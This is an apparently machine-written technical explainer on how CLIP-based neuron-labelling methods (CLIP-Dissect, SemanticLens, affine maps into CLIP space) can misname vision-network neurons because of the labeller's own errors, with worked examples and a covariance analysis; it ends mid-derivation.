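# Labeller bias in naming neurons with CLIP and other contrastive encoders

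## Background: naming one network's neurons with another network

Neuron labelling means attaching a word or short phrase to a single unit inside a neural network so that a person can tell what kind of input the unit responds to. For networks that process images, researchers often use a second network to produce the labels, most commonly CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well any piece of text fits any picture. This takes little time or money, but every label then depends on the second network's training data and is subject to its errors. A label can therefore describe how CLIP represents the images instead of what the unit responds to.

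The network whose units need names is the *target network*. The model that supplies the names is the *labeller*.

### Neurons and activations

A vision network passes an image through a series of layers, each made of many small units. A typical unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and sets a negative total to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the final output, such as the category "ferry", is right often enough. Engineers don't decide what individual units in the middle layers should do.

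Such a unit is usually called a *neuron*, and the number that neuron $i$ outputs for an image $x$ is its *activation*, $f_i(x)$. A high activation means that $x$ contains a lot of the pattern that the weights leading up to neuron $i$ pick out. Activations have no natural scale, so an activation of 3 may be large for one neuron and small for another. People therefore compare a neuron's activations across images and look at which images put it near the top of its own range.

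In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each neuron (also called a channel) applies the same weights at every position in the picture. This produces a grid of numbers that roughly maps where the neuron's pattern occurs. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) averages the grid to get one number per image, but one can also take the maximum. The choice has some effect on what counts as a strong response, because an average favours patterns that fill the frame, such as sky or water, while a maximum can be just as high for a small object in a corner.

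The labelling literature also uses "neuron" for hidden units in other kinds of network and for the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Each of these yields one number per image, which is all that a labelling procedure needs.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons of an image classifier called InceptionV1 by hand. They described edge and curve detectors in its early layers and detectors for wheels, floppy ears and dog heads in any pose in later ones. To argue that a neuron detects curves, they looked at the photographs that excite it, tested it on artificial curves with different angles and backgrounds, and rotated photographs to see whether the activation fell. Here, a neuron "responds to" a property if changing that property, and nothing else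 in the image, changes the activation. This is a stronger claim than saying that the property tends to be present when the activation is high. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between a texture detector that correlates strongly with an object and a detector for the object itself. A one-word label doesn't show which of the two a neuron is.

### Why people want a word for each neuron

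Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, explain the motive for naming neurons by comparing a network with an aeroplane. An aeroplane's wings and wheels each have a known function, which makes it much easier to check that the whole is safe, while a trained network comes with no description of its parts. In one application, they examine whether the neurons of a skin cancer classifier match the signs doctors use to judge a mole (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, change over time) or cues irrelevant to diagnosis.

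Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used neuron labels for three purposes. They studied which kinds of neuron matter most to a classifier's accuracy. They audited networks for neurons that respond to human faces, including networks trained on images with the faces blurred. They also looked for and deleted neurons that respond to written text in cases where the text happened to match the right answer, because a classifier that relies on such text will fail once the text and the object no longer match.

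All of this assumes that the label is correct. An auditor who searches ten thousand labels for "face" or "text" will not look at a neuron labelled with some other word, even if it responds to faces or text.

### How CLIP scores a word against an image

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (several hundred, in common versions), and the two lists have the same length, so one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. It helps to imagine an embedding as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Arrows that point in similar directions stand for inputs that belong together. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two arrows $u$ and $v$:

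$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths, so only direction counts. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction.

The directions come from training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models from Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied each one. Training works through these pairs in batches. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ ways to put one image with one text, and $N$ of them are right. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. For each image the training procedure computes

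$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

and adjusts both networks to make this quantity smaller. The fraction is the true caption's share of a total over all the captions in the batch, and $\tau$ is a number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The quantity shrinks when the image moves closer to its own caption, and also when it moves away from the others. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each text to all the images. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's own introduction to the model, describes the task as picking out the one text snippet among 32,768 that really came with the picture.

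A *contrastive encoder* is any pair of networks that learns in roughly this way, by pulling matching images and texts together and pushing mismatched ones apart. CLIP is the best known. SigLIP came later and uses a somewhat different training formula. Some versions are specialised, such as WhyLesion-CLIP for skin images.

A trained CLIP model can sort photographs of dogs from photographs of cats without labelled examples. One embeds the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", embeds each photograph, and checks which phrase has the higher cosine similarity to it. The same method works for any other phrase, which makes CLIP attractive as a source of names for neurons.

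But training pushes the score towards measuring how well a word suits the sort of text that people put next to an image. A person naming neurons would like the score for "water" to measure how much water the image contains. The two often agree, but they can differ because the only training signal is which text accompanied which image, and people do not write inventories. A photograph of a harbour is likely to come with text about boats or the town, and the text may not mention the water even if it fills half the frame.

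### From scores to a name

Labelling with CLIP needs a *probe set* and a *concept list*. The probe set contains the images given to both the target network and the labeller. The concept list contains the words or phrases allowed as labels; Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. The target network produces the neuron's activation for each image, CLIP produces an embedding for each image and each concept, and a rule picks the concept that best matches the neuron. CLIP-Dissect compares each concept's similarity scores across the images with the neuron's activations, while SemanticLens averages the embeddings of the images that activate the neuron most.

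Before CLIP, people either looked at the images that excited a neuron and wrote down what they had in common, or annotated images by hand so that a program could compare the annotations with the neuron's activations, as Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did in *Network Dissection*. CLIP displaced much of this work because it can use any images without annotations, and adding a concept takes only one more line in a text file.

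Some newer methods use a generative model, one that writes text freely, to propose the candidate phrases. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) does this but still uses a CLIP-like encoder to choose among them.

The concept list also limits how accurate a label can be. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) point out in *LINE* that ready-made vocabularies often lack the precise concept a neuron represents. If a neuron represents water but "water" is not on the list, even a flawless labeller will return some other word.

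### Labeller bias

*Labeller bias* is present when a label differs from what the neuron responds to because of how the labeller represents images or words.

A neuron that responds to water can be misnamed "boat" even when the probe set contains enough information to tell the two apart. For example, the probe set might contain harbours, ferries at sea, empty lakes, swimming pools, and a few boats on trailers in car parks, with both "water" and "boat" on the concept list. The neuron's activation is high for every image with water and low for the car parks. CLIP, however, may score "boat" very high on the harbours and ferries and "water" only moderately, because the boats dominate those images' embeddings. If harbours and ferries make up most of the images that strongly activate the neuron, "boat" can get the higher overall score and become the neuron's name.

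Suppose CLIP's scores were replaced with correct ones, while the neuron, the probe set, the concept list and the rule for choosing a word stayed the same. If the label changed from "boat" to "water", the labeller caused the error, but if it stayed "boat", something else did.

The example is invented, but it illustrates a real tendency. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that CLIP focuses on the salient objects in a picture and has most difficulty with things that are inconspicuous or usually accompany something else. The paper studies object recognition in photographs, not neuron naming, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that this tendency can lead to wrong neuron labels.

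Published cases of wrong labels are similar to the water and boat case. Oikarinen and Weng report a neuron that probably just detects stripes but was labelled "zebra", and another that probably detects the colour blue but was labelled "underwater". Bouanani and colleagues describe a neuron for cartons that can be labelled "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. The evidence does not quite support blaming CLIP for all of these errors. Human annotators who looked at the images for the blue neuron made the same mistake as CLIP. Bouanani and colleagues attribute the carton error to things that occur together in the images that activate the neuron most, which would mislead almost any labeller that looked only at those images.

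This kind of error can mislead an auditor. For example, a target network meant to recognise boats might rely partly on water and so fail on boats in dry dock. The water neuron is the evidence of that flaw, but if it is labelled "boat", it looks like a neuron that a boat classifier should have, and the auditor misses the flaw.

### Two other causes of a wrong label

The probe set may lack the images needed to tell two candidates apart. If every picture of water in it also contains a boat, and every boat is afloat, then "water" and "boat" appear in exactly the same images, and even perfect scores leave them tied. More images can break the tie, but a better labeller cannot. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, give an example that involves neither CLIP nor any other labelling network. They named the neurons of a scene classifier twice,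 using two collections of images that people had annotated by hand, and one neuron was named "pool-table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, so that no single word describes it. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they say it isn't detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. If a labeller returns "cat" for this neuron, the label is incomplete rather than wrong, but an auditor who sees the neuron respond to a car may wrongly suspect the labeller of an error. Sparse autoencoders are partly an attempt to split such mixtures into features with one meaning each.

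The causes can also combine. A small probe set makes the labeller's errors harder to detect, because it has fewer images that could expose a wrong word. A polysemantic neuron may be named for whichever of its meanings CLIP scores highest, so the choice among several partly correct words also depends on the labeller.

Labeller bias in the strict sense can affect a label in four ways. First, text written in the images can pull the scores towards the words it spells. Second, the labeller may rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict a concept in its training data without being part of that concept. Third, it may reflect biases in what its training data contains and how people captioned it. Fourth, it may have blind spots, which are differences or concepts that it represents poorly or not at all.

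## Choosing a labelling procedure and seeing where the labeller enters

There are three main ways to get a neuron's name from CLIP. CLIP-Dissect matches the neuron's activations with CLIP's scores, SemanticLens averages CLIP embeddings, and the third approach fits a function that maps the target network's activations into CLIP's embedding space. All three depend on CLIP, but at different steps, and they keep different amounts of the evidence from the target network.

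A small invented example shows the differences. A neuron responds to grass and ignores dogs. The probe set has four photographs, and the concept list has two words.

| Image | Activation | CLIP score for "grass" | CLIP score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 4 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Dog on sofa | 0 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Empty lawn | 5 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Car | 0 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The activations alone are enough to choose "grass" over "dog". The empty lawn activates the neuron most, and the dog on the sofa has no effect on it. CLIP's scores are less clear, because the dog on the grass scores higher for "dog" than for "grass".

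### Matching activations with scores

CLIP-Dissect starts with CLIP alone. If $I_i$ is CLIP's embedding of probe image $x_i$ and $T_j$ its embedding of word $t_j$, the products

$$P_{ij}=I_i\cdot T_j$$

fill a matrix with one row per image and one column per word. For embeddings of length 1, these products are cosine similarities. The last two columns of the table above form such a matrix.

The activations of neuron $k$ on the same images form its activation vector, $q_k=(f_k(x_1),\dots,f_k(x_N))$. A similarity function compares $q_k$ with each column of $P$, and the word whose column is most similar becomes the neuron's name.

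Labeller error enters through the columns of $P$. The column for "grass" is the only record of which pictures contain grass and how much of it. In *Network Dissection*, this record came from human annotations. If CLIP's column is wrong for the images that matter, the neuron may get the wrong name even if its activations are perfectly informative.

Oikarinen and Weng report a likely case in the first layer of the classifier ResNet-152. One neuron there activates on white backgrounds, and CLIP-Dissect missed this. They explain that the method is poor at focusing on the background. That is plausible, but they did not inspect the relevant column of $P$. The concept list may also have contributed, because a list of single words has no entry for "white background".

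CLIP's associations can also produce a correct label from images that don't contain the concept. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a known category, using a probe set with no birds. CLIP-Dissect still found the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It named two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The pictures that weakly activated the heron neurons must have happened to be the ones that CLIP scored slightly higher for "heron". If the two networks had responded to different pictures, CLIP-Dissect would still have produced a confident-looking name.

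#### Four ways to compare a neuron with a word

Oikarinen and Weng tried four similarity functions. The simplest is the cosine between $q_k$ and a word's column, which in the example gives 0.82 for "grass" and 0.68 for "dog". It did badly on real networks, and they suspect that it gives too much weight to images that don't activate the neuron highly. It found the right category for only 10% of final-layer neurons on average, against 77% for their best function. Both functions used the same CLIP scores, so a poor similarity function can produce wrong labels even when the labeller isn't at fault.

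*Rank reorder* uses only the order of CLIP's scores. It reassigns the neuron's activations, giving the highest activation to the image with the highest score for the word, the second highest to the next image, and so on. The word is a good match if this changes little. For "grass" the order is lawn, dog on grass, sofa, car, so the images keep their activations of 5, 4, 0 and 0. For "dog" the 5 and the 4 go to the two dog pictures, and the lawn gets 0 instead of 5. In their tests, Oikarinen and Weng applied this to the 5% of images that activate each neuron most.

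*WPMI*, short for weighted pointwise mutual information, starts by choosing a set $B_k$ of top images for the neuron. It then treats CLIP as a classifier that has to pick one word from the list for each image:

$$p(t\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{aP_{it}}}{\sum_j e^{aP_{ij}}}$$

The constant $a$ controls how strongly a difference in score affects the probability. The word's total is

$$\sum_{x_i\in B_k}\log p(t\mid x_i)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

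The first part is high when CLIP would choose the word for all the top images. The second part corrects for words that fit almost anything, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this correction. Oikarinen and Weng estimate $p(t)$ by averaging the word's fit over all neurons in the same layer.

Taking the logarithm turns $p(t\mid x_i)$ into $aP_{it}$ minus a quantity that is the same for every word. Ranking words by the first part is therefore the same as ranking them by their average CLIP score on the top images. The target network's activations affect this ranking only by determining which images are used. Other neurons still affect the result because they determine $p(t)$, so a neuron can get a different name in a layer full of dog detectors than in a layer with only one.

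The function that did best, *SoftWPMI*, replaces the fixed set of top images with a weight $w_i$ for each image, which stands for the probability that the image belongs in the set:

$$\sum_i\log\bigl(1+w_i\,(p(t\mid x_i)-1)\bigr)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

An image with $w_i=1$ counts as it does in WPMI, and an image with $w_i=0$ contributes nothing because the logarithm is zero. Oikarinen and Weng set the weights by rank, from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most down to 0.97 for the hundredth, and give all other images a weight of 0.

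With a long concept list, the top image counts about fifteen times as much as the hundredth, even though their weights are almost equal. If the list has 20,000 words, $p(t\mid x_i)$ averages one in 20,000. For such small values, each image adds an amount roughly proportional to $p(t\mid x_i)$ times $w_i/(1-w_i)$, and $w_i/(1-w_i)$ is 499 for the top image and 32 for the hundredth.

The name therefore describes only the very top of the neuron's activation range. A hundred images are 0.2% of the 50,000 in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs often used as the probe set. Oikarinen and Weng found that labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of images well, but that the top 1% and 5% began to include images only slightly related to the label.

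### Averaging the embeddings of the top images

In SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues start by collecting the images, usually 30, that most activate a neuron in the target network. They then crop each image to the part that activates the neuron. They find that part with Concept Relevance Propagation, which traces a neuron's activation back to the pixels responsible for it, and cut away regions whose relevance is below 1% of the highest value. Concept Relevance Propagation did not yet apply to vision transformers, so for those they approximate the relevant part by enlarging the neuron's activation map.

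From here on, everything depends on CLIP. Its image encoder embeds the $m$ crops $\tilde x_i$, and their average becomes the neuron's embedding:

$$\vartheta_k=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}I(\tilde x_i)$$

Its text encoder embeds each word inside a few templates, such as "an image of a close-up of" followed by the word. The score for a word is the cosine similarity between its embedding and $\vartheta_k$, minus the similarity between $\vartheta_k$ and the same templates without the word. The neuron gets the highest-scoring word as its name, or no name if that score is too low (below 0.025 in one analysis).

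For a given neuron, the same number is subtracted from every word's score, so the subtraction affects whether any word is good enough but not which word ranks first.

In the four-image example, without cropping, the top two images are the lawn and the dog on grass. If all image embeddings have length 1, averaging the embeddings ranks the words in the same order as averaging the images' scores. "Grass" gets (0.21 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.25 and "dog" gets (0.28 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.23, so the label is "grass".

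If we replace the lawn with a second photograph of a dog on grass that has the same CLIP scores and activation as the first, the top two images both show a dog on grass. "Dog" then gets 0.28 and "grass" gets 0.21, so the label changes to "dog" even though the neuron hasn't changed.

The new probe set still includes the picture of the dog on the sofa, and its activation of zero is evidence against "dog". But averaging uses only the top images, so the sofa picture doesn't affect the name. A neuron that responded to dogs on grass and one that responded to any grass would have the same top two images and get the same name.

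Matching can still make this mistake. With the new set, the plain cosine is higher for "dog" (0.775) than for "grass" (0.768). WPMI with the top two images also ranks "dog" first, unless its correction for common words reverses the order. At Oikarinen and Weng's settings ($a=2$, $\lambda=0.6$), that requires $p(t)$ for "dog" to be at least 1.6 times that for "grass". This could happen in practice, because image classifiers may have many dog neurons. Dreyer and colleagues counted 146 among the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of one network. Ordinary correlation, which first subtracts the mean from each list, would still be higher for "grass" (0.98) than for "dog" (0.58), because it uses the contrast between the sofa and the lawn-like pictures.

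#### What cropping and averaging can remove

Cropping gives the target network more influence over the name than using whole images does. If a grass neuron and a dog neuron share their top photographs but the relevance method highlights different regions for each, the crops will differ, and so may the names. Cropping helps most when the two things lie in different parts of the picture, and does little to separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour, texture and shape of one object.

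Dreyer and colleagues describe averaging as a way to reduce noisy background signals. It does this well if the background varies from image to image, but a companion that keeps recurring stays in the average. Bouanani and colleagues show this with a simple model of their carton neuron. Suppose CLIP's embedding of top image $i$ is

$$\alpha_i c+\beta_i f+\text{noise}$$

where $c$ is the direction for cartons and $f$ the direction for cats. Averaging the images removes most of the noise and leaves $\bar\alpha c+\bar\beta f$, with the bars standing for averages. The cat remains in the neuron's embedding whenever $\bar\beta$ isn't zero, and "cat" wins if $\bar\beta$ is large enough compared with $\bar\alpha$.

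The size of $\bar\beta$ depends on the probe set, which determines how many of the top images contain a cat, and on CLIP, which determines how far a cat shifts the embedding of an image that also contains a carton. Only CLIP's contribution is labeller bias. Bouanani and colleagues try to remove the cat direction using similar images that activate the neuron only weakly. They also weight each top image by its activation, which restores some information that a plain average discards.

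Even a faithful average may hide a difference between neurons. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of zebras and striped boarfish are close in meaning, so CLIP may place the neurons that detect them near each other, although a network that tells the animals apart could use those neurons very differently.

#### When no word is good enough

Allowing a neuron to go unnamed avoids some forced errors, but CLIP's scores also determine which neurons go unnamed. Dreyer and colleagues examined how a classifier recognises oxen and found relevant neurons that matched the empty prompt at least as well as any of their prepared concepts. Looking at the images by hand, they associated three of these neurons with Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which happen to appear with oxen in the training photographs. An auditor would want to know about such neurons. A missing name can mean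 that the list lacked the right phrase or that CLIP scored it too low, and the procedure doesn't distinguish between the two. Anyone using it should inspect the important unnamed neurons before trusting a summary of the named ones.

Dreyer and colleagues also measured how much the choice of CLIP model matters. They scored labels from 0 to 1 by how strongly each neuron responded to artificial pictures of its label. Across three CLIP models, the average score ranged from 0.49 to 0.54 for SemanticLens and from 0.576 to 0.586 for CLIP-Dissect. Adding a prompt template raised the SemanticLens average from 0.497 to 0.542 with its best CLIP model, and changed the CLIP-Dissect average by about 0.01. With standard errors around 0.03, these results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that averaging makes labels depend more on the labeller. The average scores also don't show how many individual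 names changed.

### Fitting a map into CLIP space

Matching and averaging both deal with one neuron at a time. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, instead translate a whole layer. They run the ImageNet training images through both networks and collect the target's feature vector $f(x)$, which lists all the activations in the layer, together with CLIP's embedding $I(x)$. They then look for a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that minimise the average squared distance

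$$\frac1N\sum_x\bigl\lVert Wf(x)+b-I(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

This is ordinary linear regression, with one regression for each number in CLIP's embedding. After fitting, $Wf(x)+b$ lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so one can compare it with any phrase by cosine similarity without further training.

The map learns to reproduce CLIP's image embeddings, including their errors, and CLIP also supplies the text embeddings used afterwards. If CLIP's embedding of a picture leaves out the grass, the best-fitting map should leave it out too, even if the target model has a neuron that detects grass very well.

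To limit how much a map could change the meaning of the features it translates, Moayeri and colleagues allowed only *affine* maps, which multiply the features by fixed weights and add a constant. An affine map can't build a complicated new detector out of the target's features, but it can still give weight to a feature that merely occurs alongside what CLIP represents.

Suppose the grass neuron in the four-image example is the only feature in the layer. With the original images, the regression raises the predicted "grass" score by 0.018 per unit of activation and barely changes the "dog" score. When the second image of a dog on grass replaces the lawn image, the weights become 0.009 for "grass" and 0.015 for "dog". The map now translates the grass neuron mainly as "dog", because its activation helps predict CLIP's "dog" score.

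If the layer also has a neuron that outputs 1 for every dog and 0 otherwise, the regression can predict the "dog" scores exactly from that neuron. The grass neuron's weight for "dog" then falls to zero, while its weight for "grass" is 0.0075, so it is named "grass" again. A neuron's translation therefore depends on the other neurons in the layer. The risk of naming a neuron after something it merely correlates with is greatest when CLIP represents that thing strongly but the target has no direct feature for it, because the regression then has to use correlated neurons instead.

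Some evidence suggests that the maps do more than reproduce CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues used them to let ordinary image classifiers recognise categories from text alone. Most of the mapped classifiers named colours better than the CLIP model that supplied the text embeddings. But most were barely above chance at recognising digits, which suggests that a map can't easily supply information the target lacks. Both results concern whole feature vectors, though, and even a very good fit doesn't show which of the target's features are responsible for it.

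#### From whole images to neurons

A mapped feature vector describes everything the layer represents about an image. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) give the example of a classifier that recognises a cat, for which Text-to-Concept returned "cushions". Cushions took up much of the picture but weren't the reason for the prediction.

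TEXTER keeps the affine map but changes its input. It first selects the six neurons that it estimates contributed most to the prediction. It then creates an artificial image that strongly excites those neurons, passes it through the target network and maps the resulting features into CLIP space. For the cat, the explanation became "whisker spots".

This gives the target much more influence over what the description is about, but the map is still trained to match CLIP's outputs. Yamauchi and colleagues fit it to ordinary ImageNet photographs and then apply it to artificial images, where its errors may differ. The candidate phrases also depend on the prediction. A language model writes 100 descriptions of the predicted class, and a model that can view the image writes another 30. When the prediction is "cat", the list will favour phrases about cats, whatever excited the neurons. The artificial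 image combines several neurons, so the chosen phrase doesn't name any one of them.

*MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names single neurons using a fitted linear map into CLIP space. The method multiplies the neuron's activation by a vector with a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere, then applies the map to the result. The nearest word in CLIP space becomes the neuron's name. For a sparse-autoencoder feature, the method maps the feature's direction in the same way.

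Shi and colleagues train the map with a contrastive loss like CLIP's own, rather than by ordinary regression. The loss pulls the target's activations towards CLIP's embedding of the image and CLIP's embedding of the class name that the target predicted. Because training uses the target's predictions as well as its activations, the map is tied more closely to what the network does with its features. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's range of concepts and its biases still limit how faithful the interpretations can be, but report that they could often find and manipulate useful features even where CLIP itself classified poorly.

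### Which procedure to use

Matching is the best starting point for naming individual neurons if the probe set contains good counterexamples, such as dogs without grass. A user should then either choose a similarity function that includes those counterexamples or compare the winning word with the neuron's lower activations afterwards. CLIP-Dissect is also quick. Oikarinen and Weng used it to label five layers of a common classifier in under four minutes.

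Averaging suits searches of a large network because it gives each neuron one embedding that a user can compare with any phrase. Its use of crops also suits it to small objects and parts of objects. A fitted map is better suited to explaining a whole prediction, since it takes in many neurons at once. Running two of these procedures with the same CLIP model doesn't provide an independent check, because both use the same embeddings.

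A labelling procedure can also score words without CLIP. Zaigrajew and colleagues let a language model propose words, use an image generator to draw five pictures for each word, and score the word by the neuron's average activation on them. One neuron that initially looked like a "pool table" detector responded more strongly to "weightlifting". The scores come from the target network itself, but they depend on what the generator draws. If its pictures of weightlifting always include a gym floor, a neuron that detects floors could be labelled "weightlifting".

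| Procedure | What comes from the target network | What comes from the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by cosine (CLIP-Dissect) | The neuron's activation on every probe image | The score of every word for every image |
| Matching by rank reorder (CLIP-Dissect) | The neuron's activations on its top 5% of images | The order in which each word's scores place those images |
| Matching by WPMI or SoftWPMI (CLIP-Dissect) | The choice of top images, their order in SoftWPMI, and the top images of other neurons in the layer | The probability of each word for those images, and the correction for common words |
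| Averaging (SemanticLens) | The choice of top images and the region to crop from each | The embeddings of the crops and words, and the decision to give no name |
| Affine map (Text-to-Concept) | The feature vectors of the training images and of the image to describe | The embeddings that the map learns to reproduce, and the text embeddings |
| Affine map with an artificial image (TEXTER) | The same feature vectors for training, the neurons that drive a prediction, and the features of an image that excites them | The embeddings that the map learns to reproduce, and the text embeddings |
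| Contrastive linear map (MICLIP) | The activation vectors and predicted classes | The image and text embeddings that guide the map, and the embeddings of the candidate words |

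## Working out when the labeller's errors change a label

Whether a labeller gives a neuron the right name depends mainly on whether its mistakes occur on the images that activate the neuron, rather than on how many it makes.

### Splitting the score into truth and error

Let $c_t(x)$ be the true value of concept $t$ in image $x$, for example 1 if the image shows water and 0 if it doesn't. The labeller's score is then

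$$s_t(x)=c_t(x)+e_t(x)$$

where $e_t(x)$ is the labeller error. CLIP's scores don't run from 0 to 1, but one can stretch and shift a word's scores to fit that range without changing their correlation with anything else.

The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when both tend to be high on the same images. Covariances add up, so for a neuron with activation $f$

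$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,s_t)=\mathrm{Cov}(f,c_t)+\mathrm{Cov}(f,e_t)$$

The first term on the right is what a perfect labeller would produce. If it favours "water" and the total favours "boat", the second term must have caused the change. This happens when

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,e_{\text{boat}})-\mathrm{Cov}(f,e_{\text{water}})>\mathrm{Cov}(f,c_{\text{water}})-\mathrm{Cov}(f,c_{\text{boat}})$$

The right-hand side is the lead that "water" has with perfect scores. The left-hand side is what "boat" gains from the labeller's errors.

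### Fewer errors, but a wrong label

Suppose a probe set has 1,000 images. Water appears in 200 of them, and boats appear in 100 of those 200 and nowhere else. The neuron outputs 1 for water and 0 otherwise. With a perfect labeller, the neuron's correlation is 1.00 with "water" and 0.67 with "boat".

Now suppose the labeller marks every water scene as containing a boat and misses the water in 20 of these scenes. That makes 120 errors in 2,000 judgements. The scores for "boat" match the neuron's activations exactly, with a correlation of 1.00, while "water" gets 0.94, so the neuron's name becomes "boat".

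If the labeller instead gets a random 10% of all judgements wrong, it makes 200 errors. "Water" then scores 0.73 and "boat" 0.42, so the name is right despite the larger number of errors.

| Labeller and word | Covariance with truth | Covariance with error | Total | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned errors, "water" | 0.160 | −0.016 | 0.144 | 0.94 |
| Patterned errors, "boat" | 0.080 | +0.080 | 0.160 | 1.00 |
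| Random errors, "water" | 0.160 | −0.032 | 0.128 | 0.73 |
| Random errors, "boat" | 0.080 | −0.016 | 0.064 | 0.42 |

The 100 imaginary boats are all in images that activate the neuron, and they double the covariance for "boat". The random errors are spread across all the images. They have a small negative covariance with the activation, because an error lowers the score where the concept is present and raises it where the concept is absent. But this reduces the covariance for both words by a fifth, so their order stays the same.

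Averaging the scores over the 200 images that activate the neuron still gives "boat" with the patterned errors (1.0, against 0.9 for "water") and "water" with the random ones (0.9, against 0.5 for "boat").

### When random errors matter

Random errors can still change a name if they affect one word more than another. Suppose the labeller judges boats perfectly but gets a random 15% of its water judgements wrong. The covariance is still higher for "water" (0.112) than for "boat" (0.080). But correlation also divides by the spread of each word's scores, which the errors have widened for "water". The correlation for "water" drops to 0.62, below the 0.67 for "boat".

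Errors are also more likely to change the name when the right word has only a small lead. If 190 of the 200 water scenes contain a boat, "water" leads by only 0.008 in covariance. The name then changes to "boat" if the labeller misses the water in 20 scenes, even if it judges every boat correctly. With random errors in 10% of all judgements, the expected correlations are 0.73 for "water" and 0.70 for "boat". In a probe set of 1,000 images, "boat" would come out ahead by chance about one time in five. With 10,000 images, this would happen less than one time in a hundred.

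More images reduce the effect of chance but don't correct systematic errors, which limits what statistical guarantees for neuron labels can offer. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proves that the word that best matches a neuron on a large enough random probe set matches it nearly as well overall as the best word does. One of its measures treats the neuron as on or off and counts how often this agrees with whether the concept is present. For 20,000 words and 50,000 images, the paper's formula implies a 95% probability that the chosen word's agreement is within about 2.3 percentage points of the best word's.

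But the proof takes the concept judgements as given, whether they come from human annotators or from an encoder such as SigLIP. If the labeller marks a boat as present in every water scene, a larger probe set only makes the name "boat" more certain. The stability check that Yan and colleagues propose has the same problem. It repeats the labelling on random resamples of the probe set and counts how often each word is chosen as the name, and "boat" would be chosen in nearly all of them.

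### A proof from concept bottleneck models

The best evidence on patterned errors comes from the neighbouring field of *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict a set of concepts chosen by people, such as bone spurs in an X-ray, and then use only those predictions to reach a final answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish *concept accuracy*, how well the model predicts the concepts, from *task accuracy*, how often the final answer is right. Their models need images with concept annotations, which are expensive.

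In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) use CLIP instead of annotators. They add a layer with one neuron per concept on top of an existing network, whose own weights they leave unchanged. Each new neuron computes a weighted sum of the network's activations, and training adjusts the weights in that sum until the neuron's outputs match CLIP's scores for its concept. They measure the match with a similarity function designed for CLIP-Dissect, so the training goal for each new neuron is close to the test CLIP-Dissect uses to name an existing one. To keep the concepts truthful, they discard any neuron whose similarity to CLIP's scores is below 0.45 on held-out images. This removes neurons that failed to learn from CLIP, but it can't detect CLIP's errors in the neurons that remain.

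Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, work out when such a layer learns the true concepts from a faulty labeller. Let $f(x)$ be the list of backbone activations and $\hat c(x)$ the new layer's predictions. Training follows the gradient of a loss, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. For the usual losses, the gradient for one image is proportional to

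$$(\hat c(x)-\text{label})\,f(x)^\top$$

This is a table with one number for each pair of a concept and a backbone neuron. Training on the labeller's scores $s$ ends when the average of this table is zero, so $\mathbb E[(\hat c-s)f^\top]=0$. To see whether the result is also the best fit to the truth, replace $s$ with $c$:

$$\mathbb E[(\hat c-c)f^\top]=\mathbb E[(\hat c-s)f^\top]+\mathbb E[(s-c)f^\top]=\mathbb E[e\,f^\top]$$

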